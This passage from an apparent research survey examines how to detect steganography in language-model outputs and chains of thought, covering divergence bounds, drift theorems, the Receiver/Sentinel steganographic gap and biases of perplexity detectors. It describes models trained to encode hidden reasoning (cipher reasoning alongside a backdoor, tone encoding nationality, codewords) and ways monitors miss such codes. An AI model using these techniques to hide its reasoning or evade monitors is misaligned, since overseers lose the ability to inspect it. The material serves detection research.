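The paper also gives a lower bound on the divergence between the two models. In its example, the original model gives the most likely token a probability of 0.5 and the runner-up 0.3, and the payload always requires the runner-up. Hiding 10 bits per token requires a divergence of only about 0.038 bits. But 10 bits have 1,024 possible values, and the runner-up can signal only one of them. If the best tokens for the 1,022 values that neither of the top two tokens signals share the remaining probability of 0.2 equally, the same formula gives about 1.8 bits per token, nearly 50 times as much.

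Regardless of these bounds, comparing distributions has a practical problem. The right innocent text for comparison would come from the same original model after honest fine-tuning on the same task, but an organisation that has received only the altered model doesn't have that version. Westphal and colleagues report that perplexity and divergence rose in their experiments but mostly stayed within the range they consider typical of heavy fine-tuning. An inspector who used the original model as the reference would have to set the threshold high enough to allow for that range, so small payloads would pass.

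They recommend examining the model's internal activations instead. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the secret from these activations, and the probes were up to 33% more accurate on the altered models than on the originals. This method requires access to the model's internals and prompts with known secrets. The comparison is again with the original model, so testing a version fine-tuned without a hidden channel would show whether the probes detect the channel or just the effects of further training.

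## Chains of thought: when no agreed reference exists

An inspector who suspects that a model hides messages in its chain of thought would like to compare that chain with innocent ones from the same model. In most experiments on hidden messages, researchers can produce innocent text by switching the encoding off, because it is a separate program run on top of the model. If a model learned to hide messages during training, the inspector could not switch the encoding off, because the same weights would produce both the hidden messages and the ordinary reasoning.

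### Why the usual test is circular

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, argue that the lack of an agreed reference makes the usual test circular. To build a reference from benign traces (a trace is the written record of one chain of thought), the inspector has to leave out every trace with hidden content, which already requires a way to detect hidden content. Cachin's criterion measures divergence from a known cover distribution, so it can't be applied here.

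Suppose an inspector trains a reference model on 10,000 traces without sorting them first. The model under test sometimes writes "moreover" instead of "also" as a signal. Where either word would fit, "moreover" would appear 5% of the time in honest traces, but it appears 30% of the time in this collection. Its surprisal under the reference model is therefore 1.7 bits instead of 4.3, so the signal looks fairly ordinary.

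Traces from a different model would avoid this contamination, but Anwar and colleagues note that normal reasoning varies a lot between models and training methods. A high score might only mean that the two models write differently. The inspector also has no confirmed examples of what to look for, because nobody had yet seen a production model hide reasoning in innocuous text, according to *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026).

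Without a reference, researchers mostly look for traces that seem illegible or suspicious. This can flag harmless text, and it can miss hidden content that looks completely normal. Anwar and colleagues, for example, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise loan applications and then decide on each one from its summary alone. In the training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants always accepted. The training penalised any mention of nationality and rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, so a reader looking for strange text would have found only ordinary summaries that differed in tone. The model reached about 90% accuracy, while the legitimate rule, whether income exceeds expenses, would have reached only 70%.

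Odd text can also be a harmless effect of training. If a model happens to write a strange phrase in many of its successful attempts at a problem, training may reinforce the phrase along with the reasoning that led to the solution, even though the phrase does nothing. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a passage by OpenAI's o3 with very unusual word choices and say it is unclear whether the passage is benign or an attempt at encoded reasoning.

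### Asking a judge model

The most common workaround is to have another language model judge the trace. *CLORE* (2026), a paper on making mathematical reasoning more efficient, gives a judge the problem and the response and asks what percentage of the response is illegible or irrelevant to the task. It instructs the judge to ignore whether the final answer is correct. It averages the estimates of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to reduce the effect of any single judge's bias.

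Averaging can't remove a bias that all three judges share. If commercial models have all adapted to terse, abbreviated reasoning, they may all accept text that a person couldn't follow. Each judge therefore applies its own unwritten reference for normal reasoning, which may change when the developer updates the model. The percentage also doesn't distinguish gibberish from clear but pointless remarks, so a trace with 20% of either gets the same score. A short coded instruction in a long trace would barely change the score.

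A legibility rating doesn't show whether a model uses the illegible text. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Jose found that frontier reasoning models sometimes write illegible passages within otherwise valid reasoning. Removing these passages considerably reduced the models' performance, which suggests that the models used them.

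Legible text can be misleading too, because it may not show which steps produced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each reasoning step mattered to the answer, then tested whether the important steps could be identified from the text alone. They could be identified reasonably well in incorrect responses but hardly at all in correct ones.

The 2026 evidence on frontier models is mixed. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. In October, Sullivan and Koller reproduced a passage from GPT-5's internal reasoning that METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, had uncovered. The passage includes "Ear illusions" shortly before "Now final code steps". They also cited a 2026 study by Panfilov and colleagues that found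 text that was illegible to humans in frontier models' internal traces. These examples are compatible with OpenAI's description, because a few passages don't show how common such text is.

Later reports are more pessimistic, but they concern monitorability, which is broader than legibility. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. The study tracked how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one. Base models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without a chain of thought, and a judge can't rate reasoning that a model never writes down. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that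 many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. Their evidence came from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models.

### Drift from human language

Sullivan and Koller use human language as the reference instead of benign traces. They define the language drift of a model $\pi$ as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

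Here $x$ is a prompt, and both distributions cover every combination of a trace and an answer. Drift is the extra surprisal, averaged over prompts, from using the model to predict what people would write. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that nobody can compute the human distribution, so they treat it as fixed but unknown and prove theorems about it.

The theorems compare two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict worked solutions, including the reasoning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own reasoning and gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the reasoning.

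The proofs assume a finite vocabulary and texts of limited length. They also assume that human language, the training data and the models all give every possible text a probability above zero, and that the answers in the reinforcement learning data are not all equally likely. Sullivan and Koller count any sequence of models as a reinforcement learning run if the expected reward never falls, and as fine-tuning if the average surprisal of the training data never rises.

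The first theorem states that reinforcement learning puts no upper limit on drift. The proof mixes the starting model with one that always writes the trace people are least likely to write, followed by the best answer. As the second model's share grows, the reward never falls but the drift increases without limit. As Sullivan and Koller also note, this shows that the reward permits extreme drift, not that training is likely to cause it.

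The second theorem states that drift under fine-tuning has a finite limit. A fine-tuned model has to keep predicting its training data, so it can't give a near-zero probability to any text that the data might contain. However, the limit can be so large that it doesn't guarantee readable reasoning. If one possible solution has a probability of $10^{-20}$ in human writing and $10^{-60}$ in the training data, the limit derived in the proof is at least about $10^{40}$.

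According to the third theorem, any cap on drift also caps the reward, because a higher cap always allows a higher maximum. Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that developers can't keep chains of thought monitorable without harming performance at the frontier. This claim is much stronger than the theorem supports, because drift also depends on the answers.

Suppose people solve a problem correctly 90% of the time and incorrectly 10% of the time, always in clear English. A model writes in exactly the same style but makes fewer mistakes:

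| Share of wrong answers | Drift (bits) |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.21 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.86 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.52 |

Drift grows without limit as the model approaches perfect accuracy, yet every trace stays as readable as before. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that all the drift in this theorem can come from the answers. They reply that on a task people usually get wrong, a model that wrote human-like reasoning and then answered correctly would be using the reasoning in a new sense. But the model could instead write, in ordinary English, the correct solution that people rarely find, which would count as drift even though a person could still follow it.

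The evidence from practice is more persuasive. Sullivan and Koller cite the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model whose reasoning switched between English and Chinese. Penalising the switching made the reasoning more readable but reduced performance. This is one model and one kind of illegibility, so it remains uncertain how much making reasoning readable reduces performance in general.

### Testing whether other models can follow

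Because they could not compute drift, Sullivan and Koller measured how well other models could follow the reasoning. They trained three small base models (Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B) on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained each model five times with reinforcement learning and five times with fine-tuning, using different random seeds, for 30 runs in total.

They cut each resulting trace at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three small instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, then predicted the final answer from each partial trace, without access to the problem. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. All models generated text deterministically, so random sampling did not affect the comparison.

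A second test replaced the three readers with sibling runs, meaning the other four runs of the same model with the same kind of training. The legibility columns below give the area between the two curves of correct guesses. A negative value means that readers followed the fine-tuned model's traces more easily:

| Model | Accuracy, reinforcement learning | Accuracy, fine-tuning | Legibility, outside readers | Legibility, sibling runs |
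| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 0.23 | 0.32 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

The paper labels these areas "AUC", but they are unrelated to the AUC of a detector. They probably represent small differences. If each tenth of the trace counts as one unit, −0.24 is an average difference of about 2.7 percentage points. If the whole trace counted as one unit, Qwen's 0.56 would require an average difference of more than 50 points, which seems unlikely because nobody can guess much from the earliest cuts.

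More accurate models might be easier to follow, so Sullivan and Koller repeated the comparison with checkpoints (saved versions of the models) that had similar accuracy. The outside-reader values became −0.28 for Llama, −0.18 for Gemma and 0.01 for Qwen, so accuracy doesn't explain the result. Replacing a model's trace with a different one significantly lowered the probability of its original answer in every run, which indicates the models used their reasoning.

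Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference between the models to how much each had to learn. The untrained models kept inventing and answering new questions after answering the first, and the scoring used the last answer. Untrained Qwen's first answer was right and its last wrong on 41% of problems, and its last answer was right on another 20%. About two-thirds of its improvement therefore came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn more of the mathematics, and their reasoning drifted.

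This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two models that drifted and one that did not. Qwen also differs from the other two in more than its starting ability. The fine-tuned traces may also have been easier for the readers because they imitate GSM8K's solutions, a style the readers had probably seen in training. That familiarity should have given Qwen's fine-tuned traces an advantage too, unless Qwen already wrote in that style before fine-tuning.

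The sibling test suggests that each reinforcement learning run of Llama and Gemma drifted in its own direction. With checkpoints of similar accuracy, the sibling values were −0.15 and −0.14, compared with 0.39 for Qwen. If the same happens in large models, training a monitor on the same tasks as the model it checks won't necessarily help it interpret that model's reasoning.

The outside readers are reference models too. Sullivan and Koller accept that all three have drifted from human language, but argue that they are very unlikely to have drifted to the same point, so averaging them gives a noisy approximation of human language. Averaging reduces errors that differ between readers, but not habits that instruction tuning gives all of them. Zeng and colleagues' results on detecting Claude with a GPT-4-trained reference suggest that chatbots share many such habits.

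### Why perplexity can fall while language drifts

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the base model Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained further by reinforcement learning. They picked two problems from a mathematics competition, generated 16 responses per problem with each model and measured the perplexity of every response under the base model. The further-trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, so the base model was already likely to write responses like them.

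Two problems are a small sample, but *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend on part of a larger set of mathematics problems. As reinforcement learning continued, the trained model's responses became less surprising to the base model, while the base model's responses became more surprising to the trained model.

Both findings are compatible with drift. The expected surprisal of the trained model's text under the base model is the trained model's entropy plus its divergence from the base model. Reinforcement learning typically reduces output entropy, as Yue and colleagues note, so the expected surprisal can fall even as the divergence grows.

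Suppose a base model has four ways to phrase a step. It uses three ordinary phrases with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.199, and a strange codeword with a probability of 0.001. After training, a "narrow" model uses the first phrase almost every time. A "coded" model also prefers the first phrase but uses the codeword 4% of the time. The last column measures drift as Sullivan and Koller define it, with the base model standing in for people:

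| Model | Probabilities | Entropy | Divergence from the base | Surprisal under the base | Drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 0.5, 0.3, 0.199, 0.001 | 1.49 | 0 | 1.49 | 0 |
| Narrow | 0.98, 0.01, 0.009, 0.001 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 1.03 | 1.88 |
| Coded | 0.94, 0.01, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 1.38 | 1.87 |

All values are in bits. Text from both trained models has lower surprisal under the base model than the base model's own text does, and both models have drifted. Divergence from the base model and drift differ because they average over different texts. Surprisal and divergence average over what the trained model writes, so phrases it has stopped using have little effect on them. Drift averages over what people write, so the loss of common phrases has a large effect on it and a new codeword has almost none.

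The codeword is 40 times more common in the coded model than in the base model, yet the coded model's drift is slightly lower than the narrow model's. The formal definition is therefore poor at detecting strange new language. The reader tests come closer to measuring what an overseer wants to know, because a codeword can stop readers from following the reasoning. Low perplexity under the base model isn't reassuring either, since the coded model's average perplexity stays below the original level.

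The second result from Nguyen and colleagues measures divergence in the same direction as drift. When the trained model scores the base model's responses, the entropy term belongs to the base model and doesn't change, so any rise in expected surprisal must come from the divergence. The match is approximate because they averaged perplexities instead of surprisals. If the base model is a reasonable stand-in for human writing, drift also increased in their runs, but this may be only because the trained model chose from a narrower range of ordinary solutions.

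The tasks may also explain part of the difference. Sullivan and Koller expect little change in language when reinforcement learning draws out what a model can already do, but odd language when training forces it to discover something new. They cite Yue and colleagues' finding as an example of drawing out existing abilities.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues measure what a text enables a model to do instead of judging the text itself. They give the same trace to two models, called the Receiver and the Sentinel, and ask both the same question. The Receiver may be able to decode hidden information in the trace. The Sentinel should be about as capable but unable to decode it. If the trace helps the Receiver much more than the Sentinel, it probably contains something that the Sentinel can't decode. When a model might be hiding reasoning from an overseer, the Receiver is the model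 that wrote the trace.

The measurement has four steps:

1. Choose a question with a known answer, such as the solution to the original problem or a secret that the trace might reveal.
2. Measure each model's accuracy without the trace.
3. Measure each model's accuracy with the trace. In both conditions, the model has to answer immediately, without further reasoning.
4. Subtract to find how much the trace helped each model, then compare the two gains.

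If $I_{\text{rec}}$ and $I_{\text{sen}}$ are the gains of the Receiver and the Sentinel, the steganographic gap and its normalised version are

$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}, \qquad \tilde{\Delta} = \frac{\Delta}{I_{\text{rec}}} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}.$$

A normalised gap of 0 means the trace helped both equally, and 1 means it helped only the Receiver. Any measure of success that suits the question can replace accuracy.

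In one experiment, models tracked whether a coin showed heads or tails after a series of flips. The researchers trained one model to write "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails, and a second to use only "Sun" and "Moon". With the first as the Receiver and the second as the Sentinel, the trace raised the Receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points and the Sentinel's by 37. The gap is 15 points and the normalised gap is $1 - 0.37/0.52 \approx 0.29$, so the Sentinel's gain was a little under a third smaller than the Receiver's.

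The normalised gap rose to 0.92 with a Sentinel that had learned no codewords. When the Receiver used only "Sun" and "Moon" and the Sentinel knew neither, the gap was 0.70, far above 0.29, although the Sentinel was missing two codewords in both cases. The inspector therefore has to measure how much the Sentinel misses, because the number of unknown words is a poor guide to it.

In a simpler test, the Sentinel was given traces with some words written in Rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, while the Receiver was given the originals. With Qwen2.5-14B in both roles, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words in cipher to 1 with all words in cipher. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while inserting a backdoor into a program, then asked models to recover the secret input that triggers it. The gap grew as the training examples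 increased from 2,000 to 6,000.

The size of the gap depends on the question asked. Rot13 leaves digits unchanged, so when the researchers kept the mathematical expressions as digits, the Sentinel could still use a ciphered trace to solve the problem, and the gap was close to zero. The researchers also inserted a remark about being tested into some traces, which an inspector who asked only about the answer would have missed. When they asked whether a trace contained this remark, the gap rose sharply with the amount of cipher.

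Helping the Sentinel decode the text reduced the gap. On the coin game, the Sentinel recovered the codewords more often when it had more tokens to reason about the trace. The researchers also trained a small model to paraphrase traces, rewarding it for lowering the gap and penalizing it for changing the Receiver's answer. This model nearly eliminated the gap by making the traces more useful to the Sentinel.

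Unlike any score based on probabilities, the gap can reveal a message in text whose distribution is exactly normal, because the Receiver still has to act on the message. A single hidden bit can produce a large gap if it determines the decision. But the test misses information that the Receiver uses only later, and a Receiver that recognises the test could deliberately do badly on it.

These experiments show that the gap responds correctly to codes the researchers created, which is a necessary first step. They do not show how often it would raise false alarms on ordinary frontier reasoning. The measurement also requires prompts that bring out each model's full ability. If the Sentinel could have decoded the trace with a better prompt, the measured gap is too large.

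### Does the Sentinel bring the reference problem back?

Anwar and colleagues accept that any measure of hidden information needs a baseline for what is easily accessible, and that changing the Sentinel changes the gap. The inspector no longer needs a collection of benign traces, but does need a model that is comparable to the Receiver and doesn't know the code.

An inspector can check whether the two models are comparable by measuring the gap on plain traces, where it should be close to zero. In the Rot13 experiment, replacing the 14-billion-parameter Sentinel with a 3-billion-parameter one made the gap negative at low levels of cipher. The smaller model was worse at solving the problems without the trace, so it gained more from the trace. This effect could hide a real code by offsetting the gap that the code produces.

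The loan experiment had the same problem in a more extreme form. With the base model as the Sentinel, the normalised gap for predicting the loan decision was −1.00. Both models were correct 88% of the time with the summary. That was a gain of 11 percentage points for the Receiver, and the gap implies a gain of 22 points for the Sentinel, so their accuracies without the summary were about 77% and 66% respectively. The negative gap came entirely from this difference in starting accuracy.

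Anwar and colleagues conclude that the tone was not steganographic but a public code, which any capable model can read. This follows from their definition, but it would not satisfy a regulator who wanted to know whether nationality influenced the loans. When the researchers asked the models to infer nationality from the summary, neither gained anything, so the gap was zero there too, even though the training had tied the tone to nationality.

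Checking that the Sentinel doesn't know the code is harder. In the cipher experiment, the Receiver was a version of GPT-4.1, and Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5. The researchers suggest that related models may partly share a way of decoding the text, or that stricter safeguards held GPT-5 back. If the Sentinel knows the whole code, the gap disappears. An inspector who picks a model closely related to the Receiver to match its ability therefore risks the same circularity as one who uses a contaminated collection of traces.

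An unrelated Sentinel is less likely to share the code, but it may also be worse at following honest reasoning. If reinforcement learning gives each model its own way of writing, as Sullivan and Koller's results with small models suggest, a trace could help the model that wrote it more than any other model without hiding anything. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can't distinguish deliberate concealment from a difference in ability. They recommend using several Sentinels of varying capability, since a gap that persists with very capable ones is stronger evidence of a code.

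According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic's test for encoded reasoning compares a model's reasoning traces with paraphrases of them. Another model paraphrases the traces of a model trained with reinforcement learning, and the developers fine-tune the base model separately on the originals and on the paraphrases. If training on the originals leads to better performance, their exact wording may carry hidden content. The test works only if the paraphrases remove the code and keep everything else. Some codes survive paraphrasing, and the base model might fail to learn others from the examples, so the test can miss them. A paraphrase that drops a legitimate reasoning step could also give the originals an advantage even if they contain no code.

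Anwar and colleagues suggest making the choice of Sentinel less arbitrary by fixing it to human readers, or to models that approximate them. A trace would then count as steganographic if it carried useful information that people couldn't access. That matches the purpose of human oversight, but the model and its human readers still differ in ability. On a problem that only the model can solve, an honest explanation might help the model far more than it helps any human reader.

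## Which reference agrees with human readers, and whom it misjudges

A text can be natural in the sense that a language model assigns it high probability, or in the sense that people find it easy to read and well formed. Researchers have compared the two using how long people spend on each word and how they rate whole sentences. Small or lightly trained models match reading times best, while larger models match ratings better. The choice of score also affects whose ordinary writing a detector flags as suspicious.

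### Reading times

People tend to read a word more slowly when it is harder to predict. To test a reference model, researchers record reading times and fit a regression, a formula that estimates those times from other measurements. They start with factors such as the word's length and position in the sentence, then add the model's surprisal for the word. The more the surprisal improves the estimates, the better the model matches the readers.

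Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared 17 models from three families: GPT-2 (124 million to 1.6 billion parameters), GPT-Neo (125 million to 20 billion) and OPT (125 million to 66 billion). One set of reading times came from 181 people who read ten stories at their own pace, and the other from 10 people whose eyes were tracked as they read 67 newspaper editorials. In every family and on both sets, the smallest model improved the reading-time estimates most, and each increase in size made the fit worse.

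Earlier studies had reported that better predictors of text are also better models of readers. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Perplexity is Not Always Human-Like*, tested this with 111 English models and 111 Japanese models. In English, models with lower perplexity fit reading times better (the rank correlation between perplexity and fit was −0.87). In Japanese, this held only for models with a perplexity above 400 (−0.68), and below 400 the relationship reversed (+0.53). The Japanese data contained about 6,000 reading times, compared with 215,000 for English, so the contrast between the languages is less certain than the English result.

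The amount of training probably explains most of the conflict. The English models in the 2021 study were trained on a collection of only 114 million tokens. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that most models of contemporary size fit reading times best after training on about two billion tokens and then got worse. The earlier studies therefore mostly tested models that had not reached this peak, while the 17 models in the 2022 study were well past it.

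### Why better predictors fit readers worse

Names account for much of the disagreement between large models and human readers. After "Elvis", a large model gives "Presley" a very high probability, but people still slow down at names. Oh and Schuler (2022) found that surprisal from larger models underestimated reading times at names, other nouns and adjectives, and overestimated them at some function words, such as "might".

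An invented example shows how the two errors are connected. Suppose readers slow down by 30 milliseconds at a name and by 10 at "might". A small model gives these words 6 and 2 bits of surprisal, so a rate of 5 milliseconds per bit fits both exactly. A large model gives them 3 and 2 bits, so no single rate fits both. The best-fitting rate, about 8.5 milliseconds per bit, predicts 25 milliseconds for the name, which is too little, and 17 for "might", which is too much.

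Later work traced the effect to rare words in general. In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) divided the words in four reading-time datasets into five groups by frequency. The fit declined most steeply with model size in the rarest fifth. They also compared Pythia models at different points in training. Up to step 1,000, or about two billion tokens, surprisal hardly depended on model size. From step 2,000 onwards, larger models gave lower surprisal, and by the end of training the gap was widest for rare words.

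*A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of reading in Chinese, cites a 2025 experiment in which the effect persisted in models trained without the experimental texts. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the effect, that the large models had seen those texts during training.

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading times mainly reflect simple word statistics. They calculated surprisals from counts of word sequences in six large text collections and compared them with the reading times of 470 people on 55 short passages. Single-word frequencies and pair counts generally correlated best with reading time, and longer sequences did progressively worse. Their explanation is that readers have little time to work the previous words into a full understanding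 of the sentence, because the eyes usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds and the brain has to plan that movement even earlier.

They also found that neural models fit reading times best when their surprisals are closest to simple counts. Across the saved Pythia models, the match with pair counts and the match with one measure of reading time had a correlation of 0.993. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because many properties of a model change together during training. At their best, neural models still fit reading times slightly better than the raw counts do.

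These results give the bigram table some support as a model of a reader, but only for the first moments of reading. Michaelov and Levy cite other work in which better language models more accurately predicted the N400, an electrical response in the brain about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a word appears. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports the opposite pattern for brain scans. The best model of a reader therefore depends partly on what the researcher measures.

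### Acceptability ratings

Linguists often ask people directly how natural or acceptable a sentence is. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, point out that "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are about equally acceptable, although the second is much less probable. A long sentence is also less probable than a short one, even if both are perfectly good. They therefore tested several ways to correct for word frequency and length. The most widely used is SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio:

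$$\mathrm{SLOR}(s) = \frac{\log p_m(s) - \log p_u(s)}{|s|}.$$

Here $p_m(s)$ is the probability of the sentence under the reference model, and $|s|$ is its length. The term $p_u(s)$ is the product of the separate frequencies of its words, regardless of their order. The score is high if the model finds the words much more probable in this arrangement than their frequencies alone would suggest. With invented values in bits:

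| Sentence | Log-probability, model | Log-probability, frequencies | Perplexity | SLOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I saw a cat | −20 | −32 | 32 | 3 |
| I saw a yak | −28 | −40 | 128 | 3 |
| Saw cat a I | −36 | −32 | 512 | −1 |

A filter that flags any perplexity above 100 would flag the sentence about the yak as well as the scrambled sentence. SLOR gives the two good sentences the same score and the scrambled one a much lower score.

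To get sentences of varying quality, Lau and colleagues used machine translation to turn English sentences into another language and back, which introduced errors. Crowd workers then rated 2,500 sentences based on the British National Corpus. The table gives the correlation between each score and the average rating, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Score | Bigram model | Small neural network |
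| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability of the sentence | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Average log-probability per word | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| SLOR | 0.34 | 0.53 |

The second row is equivalent to using the logarithm of perplexity, which matched the ratings poorly under either model. Changing the formula improved the neural network's correlation with the ratings as much as replacing the bigram model did, and the two changes together doubled the correlation from 0.26 to 0.53. For comparison, one person's ratings had a correlation of about 0.7 with the average of everyone else's.

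Lau and colleagues also scored sentences by their least expected words, adjusted for frequency. On sentences from English Wikipedia, the worst word gave a correlation of 0.51, while the third-worst gave 0.62, better than SLOR at 0.57. One very surprising word may be a poor sign that people would object to the sentence, which matters for windowed filters because they keep the highest value they find.

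A neural model isn't always necessary. *Do we need neural models to explain human judgments of acceptability?* reports that, on essays by non-native writers of English, a model that counts four-word sequences predicted native speakers' ratings about as well as neural models did, with correlations of 0.528 and 0.527. Misspellings, word order and word similarity together reached 0.494. Simple cues may be enough when errors are as visible as they are in these essays.

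### Should the correction depend on the model?

SLOR subtracts the full effect of word frequency, whichever model computes the probability. This can overcorrect when the model is good at predicting rare words. Suppose that with a larger model, the yak sentence gets a log-probability of −22 and the cat sentence still gets −20. SLOR then rises to 4.5 for the yak sentence and stays at 3 for the cat sentence, so the yak sentence is rated more natural because it contains a rare word.

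Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, replaced the fixed correction with one fitted to human ratings. In their score, called MORCELA,

$$\text{acceptability} \propto \frac{\log p_m(s) - \beta \log p_u(s) + \gamma}{|s|},$$

$\beta$ sets how much of the frequency effect to remove, and $\gamma$ adjusts for length. Setting $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$ gives SLOR. With $\beta = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 0$, both sentences in the example score −3 under the larger model.

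The tests covered Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and OPT models of up to 30 billion, using 1,450 example sentences from a linguistics journal. The best $\beta$ was always below 1 and generally fell as models got larger. The best $\gamma$ was always positive, which means that dividing by length alone favours long sentences too much. For the two largest Pythia models, MORCELA raised the correlation with human ratings by up to 0.17 over SLOR. The reported reduction in error implies that the correlation rose from roughly 0.49 to 0.66, compared with a correlation of 0.86 between two groups of human raters.

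The correction should therefore vary with the model, at least for sentences like these. But fitting it requires human ratings, and values fitted to short examples from a linguistics journal may not suit chatbot prompts. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that PenLP, which corrects for length, has replaced SLOR as the best score for more recent models. This is consistent with newer models needing less correction for word frequency.

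Even with a correction, a single threshold is poor at separating good sentences from bad ones. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) found an AUC of at most 0.75 for separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, across two models and all the scores tested. Given two sentences that differed only in the relevant piece of grammar, the same models chose the grammatical one about 80% of the time. A filter has the harder task because it compares prompts on different subjects and in different styles.

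### Expected by a model or natural to a reader

Larger models match acceptability ratings better than smaller models do but match reading times worse, in both cases partly because they are better at predicting rare words. Tjuatja and colleagues suggest that word frequency affects people more while they read than when they judge a finished sentence. A paragraph full of obscure chemical names may therefore be easy for a large model to predict but slow for most people to read, though they may still rate it as good English.

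How natural a text seems to people and how much a strong model expects it are therefore different things, and lowering a reference model's perplexity doesn't necessarily make it agree better with readers. The model that best predicts reading times may also not be the best detector. The Pythia copies from around step 1,000 fit reading times best, while the best detectors in the 2023 tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues came from later in training. None of the reading or rating experiments used strings that an attacker had optimised, so they don't show which reference would agree with people about those.

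### Essays by non-native writers

A detector that flags predictable text can harm people who write with a limited vocabulary. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones as AI-generated. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays.

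The two groups of writers also differed in age and task, so we can't be certain that language background alone caused the gap. An editing experiment is more informative. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, the average flag rate fell to 11.8%. When ChatGPT simplified the word choices in the American essays, the rate rose to 56.7%. ChatGPT edited both sets of essays, so its involvement can't explain why the rates moved in opposite directions.

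The study was small, and most of its detectors used GPT-2. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, replied that its product had a significant gap only for texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). This is the company's own claim, and even if it is true, the gap still affects short answers. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports a later test of sixteen systems, which still flagged essays by learners of English more often.

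### What editing does to the score

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided comparing different groups of writers. They used 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, each paired with a version that a native-speaking professional had edited. (One of the researchers works for the company that supplied the manuscripts.) Manuscripts from before ChatGPT are almost certainly human-written, so any flag is a false positive. These are the rates for five of the 13 detectors:

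| Detector | Original flagged | Edited version flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-likelihood | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The log-likelihood detector flagged nearly everything, so its default threshold is useless for these manuscripts. The study had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, so the high rate isn't evidence of bias against non-native writers in particular. The near-zero rate for Binoculars is encouraging, but a detector that rarely flags any text would get the same result, and the test didn't include machine-written manuscripts to rule that out.

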